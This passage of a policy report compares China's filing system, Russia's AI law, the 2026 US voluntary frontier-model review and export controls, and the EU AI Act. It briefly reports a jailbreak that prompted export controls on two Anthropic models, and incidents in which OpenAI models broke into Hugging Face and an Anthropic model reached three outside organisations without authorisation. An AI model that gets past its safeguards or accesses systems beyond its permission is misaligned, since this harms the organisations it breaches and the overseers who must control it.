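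The last test in the table prevents a company from passing by training its model to refuse every political question. Its questions must cover China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and the model may refuse no more than one in twenty. Together the tests favour a model that discusses politics in acceptable terms. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in December 2025 that China's standards for generative AI reflect its leaders' concern about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable.

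None of the tests measures whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, break into a power company's computers or evade its developer's control. The closest entries on the list are promoting terrorism and endangering someone's health. TC260's 2024 document told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for malware and biological and chemical weapons. But it included no test questions or pass mark for these risks, and the 2025 standard leaves the advice out. The standard does require some technical security work, including software audits and searches for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

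The same pass marks would be too lenient for catastrophic risks, even with different questions. One unacceptable answer in ten may be tolerable when the harm is an insulting paragraph, especially if a filter catches some of them, but that rate would be far too high if the answers were usable instructions for a weapon. A completed Chinese filing therefore provides little evidence about the dangers that the US bills are meant to prevent.

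### From the local office to the public register

A provider applies through the CAC's office in its province or city, and the national office completes the filing. A company that only connects its app to an already filed model can use a simpler procedure, called registration, which the local office handles. Under TC260-003, a company that builds on someone else's foundation model must choose one that has been filed. An app already in use must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number.

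After launch, providers must still cooperate with inspections under the Interim Measures and explain where their training data came from, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, the authorities can suspend the service. Under the 2025 standard, providers should also repeat their own assessments after an important update.

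By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 services and registered 955 apps or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the totals ten months earlier at 748 and 435. The pace rose during the year, from 48 filings in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, to 133 in September and October. The autumn batch included three services that run on mobile phones and one designed to interact like a human.

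It is much harder to find out how long a filing takes. The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision, and the CAC's notices list successes but not the number of applicants who failed, gave up or are still waiting. In *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024), the Financial Times reported that officials from the CAC's local offices were testing companies' models with batches of questions. An employee of one company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the whole process took months. That is one company's experience from the early period, when officials had handled far fewer filings.

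### Has filing become a licence?

On paper, a filing is a notification. The Interim Measures don't explicitly let the CAC refuse one, and they treat permits separately, requiring them only where another law does. For the filing procedure, they refer to the 2022 algorithm rules, which let a provider file up to ten working days after its service starts. TC260-003 allows a company to report that its service meets only some of the requirements, if it explains the failures and how it will fix them. The number of completed filings grew by two-thirds in ten months, which does not suggest that officials are turning most companies away.

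But a company would be unwise to rely on the wording alone when launching a public chatbot. Lawyers writing on Mondaq describe the security assessment as a pivotal step in entering the market. Apps must display a filing number, so an unfiled service is easy to spot, and other companies cannot properly build on an unfiled model. Large foreign firms also file. Apple completed a filing in November 2026 to add iPads and laptops to its Apple Intelligence service, according to a headline beside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). If the Hangzhou company's account is typical, officials also act as a licensing office would, testing the product and sending it back until they are satisfied.

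For public chatbots, filing works much like prior approval. It covers only release to the public, not training or internal deployment, where several of the US proposals would begin. The CAC has not published how many applications it has rejected or why, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review is a serious obstacle or mostly paperwork.

China added more rules in 2026. Han Kun's lawyers list new measures on human-like interactive services, and China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports tougher enforcement, driven partly by the duty to label AI-generated content. In July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a second draft revision of the general rules for internet services (*国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知*, 2026). Article 8 would forbid running an internet information service without approval from the telecommunications authority. This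 would be a licence for online services in general, granted by an agency other than the CAC. The draft's new section on AI covers labelling, recommendation algorithms and the response to larger safety risks, according to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026).

China still has no single national AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that the government promised in November 2026 to speed up work on one. Such a law could extend supervision to training or catastrophic risks, or leave the filing system much as it is.

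### What China's open-weight models show

China's AI industry has grown quickly under these rules. In November 2026 alone, Alibaba, Zhipu and Baidu all released new models, and speakers at a conference in Lisbon said foreign companies were adopting open models because they are cheap and easy to deploy, according to Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026). Xinhua is a state news agency with an incentive to report good news, but there are other signs of growth. People founded 55,000 generative AI companies in China in the first half of the year, 28 per cent more than a year earlier, as MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports. Investors put more than 95 billion yuan into Beijing's AI industry over the same period, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026).

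China's experience is good evidence against the claim that any compulsory check before release will stop an AI industry from developing. It is weak evidence about how much full prior approval would burden companies, because China requires much less. A company can write 2,000 test questions and grade the answers with ordinary staff, but testing whether a model helps people make weapons takes scarce experts, secure facilities and often long experiments. Requiring approval before training would also add a delay that China's rules don't impose.

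Open-weight models are an especially poor way to judge the system. The Interim Measures regulate services that generate content for the public, and they do not mention publishing a model's weights. A developer that only uploads weights arguably offers no such service, so its success may not depend at all on the CAC's tolerance. The tests also can't stop a user abroad from retraining a published model to discuss forbidden subjects.

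The figure of 55,000 new companies is weak evidence about how much the rules burden the industry. Companies have completed only 2,200 filings and registrations since the register began, so most new firms have probably never been through either procedure. No one can observe how the Chinese industry would have developed without the rules. Public money and a large pool of engineers may have outweighed the burden of compliance, and some small companies may have dropped plans for a public chatbot without appearing in the statistics. CSET also doubts that firms rushing to build new models will give the standards their full attention. If that doubt is justified, the industry's growth is even weaker evidence about the burden of following them.

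### Russia's draft and the law that replaced it

Russia's Ministry of Digital Development began with a much broader draft in March 2026, which would have created three official categories of AI model, called sovereign, national and trusted. The first two were for models built in Russia by Russians on data from Russian sources, while trusted models would have gone on a special register, according to the Russian news site www1.ru's *The Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law* (2026). The draft also contained rules on labelling AI content and liability for deepfakes, and the ministry planned for it to take effect on 1 September 2027.

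Two provisions of Russia's draft framework resembled testing before release. According to Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework*, operators would have had to test their systems for uses that could break Russian law, and federal bodies responsible for information protection would have checked the security of trusted models. The first requirement is closer to China's content tests than to testing for dangerous abilities. Unlike China's filing duty, however, the draft was meant to tighten supervision of both development and deployment.

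A presidential council that reviews civil legislation criticised some of the draft's provisions, according to the law firm Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By June the government had a rewritten text of 13 articles. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth* (2026) reports that this version dropped compulsory labelling, postponed the rules on copyright and liability, and kept only the sovereign and national categories. This removed the trusted category, to which the state security checks belonged. The title also changed, from the principles of state regulation to support for the development of AI.

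The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the bill on 8 July, and President Vladimir Putin signed it later that month as Federal Law 243-FZ. The Association of European Businesses' *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) stresses that the law is not comprehensive and concentrates on large foundation models. These must have at least a billion parameters, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). (A model's parameters are mostly its weights.)

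"Large" is a generous description. By the formula used for compute thresholds, training a model with a billion weights on a trillion tokens takes

6 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²¹ operations

or about one seventeen-thousandth of the 10²⁶ that triggers many frontier proposals. A low threshold would matter a great deal if it led to a demanding review. In Russia it leads mainly to eligibility for state support, although the law does place some obligations on large models. How heavy these become will depend on secondary rules, the first of which Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, expected in autumn 2026.

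Russia probably retreated more because it has little domestic AI to regulate than because it prefers light regulation. Almost all of its major AI systems are based on foreign models, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). Strict rules for domestic developers would have burdened the few companies the government wants to encourage, without reaching the foreign laboratories that made the underlying models.

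Russia has a lighter law and a weaker AI industry than China, but this doesn't show that regulation does no harm. Russia was already behind when Putin signed the law, which is only a few months old and can't have changed much. On 26 November, Putin called for an updated national AI strategy and more support for Russian-made models, Xinhua reports.

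## Has the voluntary US review of 2026 become a licensing system?

Critics say that the US government's review of frontier models is in practice a licence, like China's filing system. The review is officially voluntary, and the executive order behind it states that it does not create a licence. But within weeks of that order, Anthropic had taken its two most powerful models offline because of a government directive, and OpenAI had released new models only to partners the government approved. The leading American laboratories have no general legal duty to seek approval, but they now have strong practical reasons to seek it anyway.

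### From little oversight to early access

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Donald Trump rescinded a Joe Biden order that had asked developers to carry out safety evaluations. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes the administration's first year as a systematic dismantling of Biden's work on AI safety. Government testing continued on a small scale under agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public reporting of the results or include every frontier developer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

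The administration's attitude changed in the spring of 2026. Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public because it feared criminals would exploit the model's hacking skills. Developments Today's *From Mocking Safety Tests to Rebuilding Them* treats this decision as the apparent turning point in Washington.

In early May the Commerce Department announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST also announced a task force drawn from several agencies, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The companies signed voluntarily, but Axios reported that they saw cooperation as a way to avoid more draconian steps.

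Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said that Trump might soon order compulsory government testing before release, Developments Today reports. Compulsory tests with the power to refuse release would have resembled FDA drug approval, but the White House drafted something much milder.

### The order Trump did not sign

On 20 May the White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing ceremony the next day. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had telephoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's concern that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice, slow American companies and let China take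 the lead.

Under a leaked draft of the order, a developer could have voluntarily asked whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model" and then given the government early access. The draft already included a clause stating that it did not authorise a licence. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought it was about as modest a measure as the government could have written.

But they accepted that the draft's 90-day review period was a real cost. They also questioned whether CAISI had enough staff to do the work, and cited the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who had pointed to a recent three-month period with six model releases. At that rate, if every model went through the full review, the average number under examination at once would be

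2 models a month × 3 months = 6 models

A 30-day review would reduce this to two. It would also leave less time for difficult tests, and a reviewer who found something worrying in the fourth week would have little time to investigate it.

The president's supporters disagreed about the draft too. Days before the cancelled ceremony, the commentator Steve Bannon and more than 60 others on the populist right urged Trump to make testing mandatory. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among the officials who wanted the order signed. Trump signed a version less than two weeks later, with the review period cut from 90 days to 30, as Tom's Hardware reported.

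### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June as Executive Order 14409. Much of the order concerns defending computer systems against attack. Section 3, on new models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers.

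The benchmark measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. The developer of Heron, the imaginary model used earlier to illustrate prior approval, could calculate from two numbers whether a compute threshold applied, but under the order it has to ask the government whether Heron is covered.

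Unlike a compute threshold, a test of ability can identify a small model that is unusually good at hacking. Keeping the test classified also makes it harder for developers to train for. But this benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would fall outside the definition if it were mediocre at breaking into computers.

Once the NSA has designated a model, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, so that organisations such as critical infrastructure operators can strengthen their defences early. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If the developer planned to give Heron to a group of banks and power companies on 1 April, it could open the model to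 officials on 2 March. The order sets no minimum wait between the partners' access and a public launch.

Section 3 also has no approval step. It does not specify what officials should do if they find a serious danger, and it gives them no power to refuse a release. It does not mention training or internal deployment either, although a developer may ask about a model still under development.

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give federal agencies, and provides that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer facing pressure to delay a model could therefore quote 3(c) to officials but could not sue under it.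 An agency that wanted to restrict a model could still look for authority in other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

### The export controls on Anthropic

Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and a government order restricting it followed on 12 June (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, 2026). The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that also covered a second model, Mythos 5. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

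Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* gives the letter's main legal basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department also cited a regulation that lets it impose a licence requirement by notifying a company individually, without first writing a general rule. The letter did not rely on Executive Order 14409. S&P Global (2026) reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that no other agencies had reviewed the action and that none had needed to.

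Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably distinguish them from foreign users, so it shut off both models for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 remained available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The firm calls the restriction the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

The apparent reason was a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards. The analysis firm RANE (2026) describes reports that Amazon had told the administration about a jailbreak affecting Mythos 5, which raised fears that China could gain access. Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible way around Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity work. It called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. It also warned, in a statement quoted by LBC, that applying the same standard to everyone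 would in effect halt all new frontier releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this argument, but it is a serious one. Researchers regularly find new jailbreaks, so few models would stay on the market if a single jailbreak were enough to withdraw one.

The department relaxed the restriction in stages. By the end of June it no longer required a licence to give Mythos 5 to named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Tech Policy Press quotes that letter. Anthropic later said the government had lifted the controls on both models, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Everhem's *The Anatomy of Algorithmic Export Control Revocation* dates the return of worldwide access to 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

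The department's legal theory is open to doubt. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But someone who uses Fable 5 through Anthropic's servers receives answers, not the model's weights. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that the letter targeted the models without identifying any controlled information in their answers. It adds that the department had previously said that potential access alone was not a "release" of technology. The department might have had a stronger legal case if it had added the models to its published list of controlled items. The controls ended within three weeks, which left little time for a court to rule on the question.

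While it lasted, the requirement was a licence with legal force, but it applied to only one company and the department imposed it after the launch. If US practice in early June had required approval before release, Fable 5 would presumably have stayed offline until officials approved it. The case is therefore poor evidence that a licensing system already existed, but it gave every other developer a good reason to consult the government before its next launch.

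### The restricted release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's next release looked more like a case of prior approval. In the weeks after the order, the company made its new GPT-5.6 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, available only to partners the government had approved. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy presents this as the government using the voluntary system to shape the terms of a release, and mentions no export-control letter or other legal order behind the restriction.

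This matters because the government apparently got a similar result without using a legal power. Anthropic had to obey the Commerce Department, whereas OpenAI seems to have accepted a customer list as a condition of launching at all, or of launching without a dispute. The order provides for the government to help choose early partners, so a limited first release is consistent with its text. But if a developer would have preferred to sell to everyone at once and believed that officials would stop it, we learn little from the order's description of the process as voluntary.

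There is little evidence, however, about OpenAI's motives. Frontier developers sometimes limit a launch for their own reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April without a government order. OpenAI may also have wanted cyber defenders to have its models before attackers did. Outsiders could not tell whether officials had privately asked OpenAI to limit the launch or the company had already decided to do so.

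### The August framework and the models outside it

The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a voluntary way to test the hacking abilities of advanced American models. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not released the text.

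Because the framework is unpublished, the exemptions are clear only in outline. The order excludes any model that scores below the NSA's threshold, however dangerous it may be in other ways. Submission is voluntary, so models that developers don't submit also escape review. If Stanciuc's description is complete, foreign models are outside the framework too. The order doesn't expressly exempt open-weight models, though the framework may treat them differently. Giving access first to the government, then to partners and then to the public suits these models badly, because it depends on the developer controlling who has the model.

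Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know in October which models were covered. Conner also asked who had access to the framework and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could matter a great deal to the UK's AISI, which needs developers' agreement to test their models.

### Legal duty and practical pressure

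The administration bases its position on the text of the order. The president has created no licence, no official has a general power to refuse a release, and a developer can ignore the framework without breaking any of its rules. When Trump postponed the May draft, he said he did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. If only legal duties count, the United States has no licensing system.

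Critics focus on what would happen to a company that refused. Reddy argues that the incentives have the same effect as a legal requirement. The benchmark is secret, so a developer has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. Early partners can gain a commercial advantage, and the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the criteria for choosing them are still undefined. Developers may also cooperate hoping to avoid stricter laws.

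| Step | Legal duty | Practical pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether a model is covered | None under the order | The benchmark and its threshold are classified |
| Give officials up to 30 days of access | None under the order | The government helps choose early partners, and refusal may invite stricter rules |
| Wait for officials before a public launch | None under the order | The Commerce Department might impose export controls, as it did in June |
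| Obey an export-control letter | Yes, for the company and models named | The company must also stop serving Americans if it can't tell them from foreigners |

In practice, the threat comes from the measure in the table's last row, which rests on a different law from the order. Asking only whether the order creates a licence is therefore misleading. A voluntary review works very differently when the government that invites a company to take part can also restrict the company's product at short notice.

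Developers have more reason to fear the uncertainty of a suspension than the lost days of sales. If a company considered only those days, it might prefer a repeat of the June suspension, which lasted 19 days, to a full 30-day review, so the threat may be weaker than it looks. But on 12 June nobody could know that the suspension would be so short. Customers also lost the models without warning in the middle of their work, while a planned review can overlap with the developer's own testing.

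Some companies can also refuse more easily than others. A large laboratory with government contracts, foreign customers and a public launch date has a lot to lose. A small firm that sells a specialised hacking model to a few American clients might never come to the government's attention. The Congressional Research Service warns that the system could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models narrowly, or the review is too short. Reddy thinks major developers are unlikely to decline after the events of June, partly because the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That seems right for the best-known laboratories, but it is much less certain for other developers.

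The present system therefore resembles licensing for a handful of companies, but it lacks much of what makes licensing predictable. A licensing law such as the MONITOR Act can set the standard a developer must meet and give the developer a decision that a court can review. Under the present system, a developer can spend 30 days with government testers and receive no formal approval, and nothing in the order would stop the Commerce Department from acting against it a week later. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned of something like this in May, when they said that without settled rules the government would get access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case.

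### Since October

Control over the review has moved closer to the president. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in early October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. That month he also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported on 12 October, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House.

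CAISI's place in the system has been uncertain all year. Its staff had to take down the announcement of new testing agreements soon after posting it, according to a source cited in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). The June order did not mention the centre, but by October Reuters was describing CAISI as part of the administration's framework for testing models before deployment.

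Its resources are small for that job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Even if the centre spent its whole budget on testing, it would have about $417,000 per model at the release rate Chilson noted, 24 a year. The NSA can contribute its own staff, but its part of the work is classified. The centre has had no permanent head since its last director resigned, and it has stopped publishing its research.

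The administration has also kept the framework secret. In September it reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, but later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that signed a separate voluntary accord in September have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

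Some observers already treat the review as a form of approval. The title of Conner's 13 October article calls it a "de facto" licensing system. Hashim and colleagues imply the same when they describe the MONITOR Act as formalising current practice. These are informed judgements, but outsiders cannot observe the process. They cannot tell whether officials approved a model released since October, raised no objection to it, or were never asked.

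## How does the European Union's risk-based law differ from prior approval?

A company can release a frontier model in the European Union (EU) without anyone's permission. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires the company to notify officials, test the model and limit the dangers it finds, but the company decides when the model is ready. After release, the AI Office, which belongs to the European Commission (the EU's executive), has the legal power to investigate the model and have it withdrawn. Most other AI products can also be released without permission, but a few must first pass an outside check.

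### Rules for uses and rules for models

One set of rules in the EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by their use. The Act bans practices such as harmful manipulation and places heavy requirements on high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, and others appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, education, credit and policing. Lighter transparency rules require chatbots to disclose that they are machines and deepfakes to be labelled. The Act places almost no requirements on spam filters and most other software.

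The law's risk categories do not suit a language model, which might sort spam for one customer and rank job applicants for another. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for such models, and legislators added them during negotiations. Every company that offers a general-purpose model must now document it, give information to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Companies whose models may pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm across the EU, have further duties.

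The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Heron, the imaginary frontier model from earlier, is at thirty times this threshold, and even GPT-4 exceeds it. Since computation is only a rough guide to danger, the Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, and a company can argue that its large model does not.

### How software that ranks job applicants reaches the market

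Software that reads CVs and ranks applicants is probably high-risk, because Annex III covers recruitment. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only detect duplicate applications. But the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which includes predicting from a CV how well someone would do a job.

The vendor starts with risk management. It works out how the software could harm applicants, perhaps by marking down women who have taken a career break, then reduces that risk and keeps reviewing it. It also checks that the training data are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. To look for bias, it may need to know applicants' ethnicity or health, which data protection law normally shields. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, allows the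 vendor to use such data where strictly necessary, provided it protects them and deletes them afterwards.

Next, the vendor tests the software against measures and thresholds it set in advance. Suppose it enters CVs from 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 equally qualified women, and the software shortlists 300 men and 210 women for interview. The women's chance of an interview is then 70% of the men's. The AI Act does not specify whether such a gap is acceptable, though discrimination law may forbid it. Unlike China, the EU leaves sample sizes and pass marks to the vendor and to technical standards, which are still unfinished.

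The vendor records all this in technical documentation, writes instructions for employers, and designs the software to keep logs and let a person overrule it. The vendor also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for keeping its products in line with the law.

The next step is the conformity assessment. For hiring software, the vendor does this alone, by checking its own documentation and quality system against the Act. It signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark also found on toys and kettles, and registers the software in an EU database. It can then start selling the software, even if no official has examined it.

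Many high-risk systems do not need to be checked by an outside assessor, called a notified body. According to the European Parliament and Council, of the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems such as facial recognition can need one, and a vendor may assess its own biometric system if it fully applies official standards. AI inside a regulated product follows that product's own procedure, which for many medical devices includes an outside check. The Omnibus clarifies that adding AI to a product does not by itself make an outside check compulsory.

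When the law requires a certificate from a notified body, a product that is refused one cannot go on the market. This is effectively prior approval, although an independent assessor makes the decision instead of a government regulator. The Omnibus makes the AI Office responsible for these assessments when the same company makes both the biometric system and the general-purpose model it is built on, but the Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies.

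After the sale, the vendor must monitor how the hiring software performs and report serious incidents. The employer must tell applicants that it is using the software and assign a competent person to oversee it. A national authority can demand the software's documentation and order the vendor to correct or withdraw the product.

### How a frontier model reaches the market

The company training Heron must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Planning a run of that size takes months, so the duty will usually arise before training begins. If the run lasted 90 days at a steady pace, Heron would pass the threshold on the third day. The notice resembles the first stage of prior approval, but the Commission has no application to grant or refuse.

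Article 55 then requires the company to evaluate Heron, including by attacking it as an adversary would, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not. A company that does not sign must show compliance in some other way and can expect more questions. Signing does not prove compliance or create a legal presumption of it.

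Under the Code, the company writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk and what it will do at each. It studies the dangers specified in the Code, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Independent evaluators must also test Heron, unless it is similar to a model already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The company should go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

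The company explains that judgement in a Model Report, which also describes the tests and safeguards. The report is close to a safety case, but the company normally sends it to the AI Office by the day of release and does not have to send it early enough to affect the launch. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. Such late delivery would make no sense under prior approval, because the report would be the company's application.

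Suppose again that nobody can tell how much Heron would help a novice build a biological weapon. The company could add safeguards, leave a margin for error, and release the model with a written explanation. The AI Office might find the explanation unconvincing, but customers would already be using Heron while the Office investigated. The Code also gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days to report a death.

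| Stage | Ranking software in the EU | Heron in the EU | Heron under full prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | No notice | Notice to the Commission | Notice, risk assessment and permission |
| Before release | The vendor assesses itself and registers the product | The company evaluates the model and writes a Model Report | The company submits a safety case and outside tests |
| Decision to release | The vendor | The company | The authority |
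| After release | A national authority can order correction or withdrawal | The Commission can demand changes, withdrawal or recall | The authority enforces conditions and can withdraw approval |

### What the AI Office can do after release

The AI Office can demand documents and information about a model. If these are insufficient, or if its panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then tell the company to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes dialogue as the preferred first tool, with the formal powers for when dialogue is not enough. During the process, a company can also offer commitments, which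 the Commission can make legally binding.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a ceiling of 1 per cent for withholding information or access, but Article 101 of the Act applies the 3 per cent ceiling to those failures too.

The Omnibus gave the Office further powers over products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, whose maker also developed the underlying model. For these products, officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until the company cooperates.

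The Office can do much more than American officials can under the June executive order, but it has to learn of a danger before it can act. After OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

### What has started and what the EU postponed

The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and, for older models, from the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

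| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency rules, and the Commission's power to enforce the rules on models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material; older generators must mark their output |
| 2 August 2027 | General deadline for models released before August 2025 to comply |
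| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The Omnibus, which EU legislators adopted in July 2026, postponed the rules for Annex III by 16 months and those for products by a year. It did not delay the duties on general-purpose models. Legislators postponed the rules mainly because Europe's standards bodies had missed an August 2025 deadline for the technical standards that specify what companies should do and what authorities should check. Many national authorities were not ready either.

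The vendor of hiring software does not yet have to go through the procedure described above, and may avoid it for years. If it starts selling a design before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that design without a conformity assessment until it makes a significant change. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption spares companies from revisiting old products, but it also rewards vendors for rushing out poorly tested ones just before the deadline.

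The AI Office has started using its powers over models, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The Commission did not name the companies. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said it had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

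In September, a Commission spokesman took a sharper tone, telling AI companies to get their practices in order and saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also called the Act "fully enforced", although its rules on high-risk systems would not apply for more than another year.

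In October Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about that summer's incidents, the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had found the two companies' voluntarily supplied documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By early December the Office had apparently only asked questions, and it had announced no fine, restriction or recall.

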